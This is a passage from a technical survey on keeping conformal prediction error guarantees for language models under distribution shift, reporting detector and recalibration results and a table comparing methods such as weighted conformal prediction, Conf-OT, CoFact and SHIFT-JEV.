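In the experiments, detectors based on confidence or embeddings almost never raised an alarm when only the mix of correct answers changed. A test that compared the frequencies of predicted labels with their earlier values caught 95% of these shifts with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 inputs. Even with an alarm, many streams still exceeded the limit after a switch to MMLU questions. The stricter cut-off reduced the share of streams above the limit from 98% to 44% with the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% with the larger one.

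Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts the method has not seen, and their formal result covers only domains with labelled calibration data. Labels clearly helped on one new domain, a set of customer requests. After further training, and with a new cut-off based on 160 labelled requests, the larger model answered 67% of requests, and 3.5% of its answers were wrong. Without the new cut-off, it answered none. On a harder set of banking questions, even labels did not produce a usable cut-off.

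The main options compare as follows:

| Method | Data from the new domain | Main assumption | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | A few hundred labelled cases | Later cases resemble the labelled ones | At least 1−α on average | Rare classes stay uncovered |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Unlabelled inputs | True density ratios; same answer for the same input | At least 1−α on average | Extreme or wrong weights |
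| Fixed weights | None | The user picks weights in advance | 1−α minus an unknown loss | The old cases are too different |
| DS-CP | A batch of unlabelled prompts | Similar embeddings have similar scores | 1−α minus an unknown loss | Harder questions on the same topic |
| Nearest neighbours | The new input only | Close neighbours have similar scores | None of its own | No close neighbours |
| Conf-OT | A batch of unlabelled images | No shift after calibration; same label mix | About 1−α on average | Weak classes; a new label mix |
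| Adaptive conformal inference | The correct answer after each prediction | Prompt feedback | Average error approaches α over time | Missing feedback; slow adjustment |
| CoFact | A stream of unlabelled prompts and answers | Truth of claims unchanged; simple density ratios | Average error approaches α if change slows | Changed facts; the first prompts after a shift |
| Screening, as in SConU | The new input only | Unfamiliar questions look unusual | Only for questions like the calibration ones | Confident errors pass |
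| SHIFT-JEV | Labelled cases for each known domain | New inputs resemble a known domain | Error among answers below α, with 90% probability, in known domains | New domains; very few answers |
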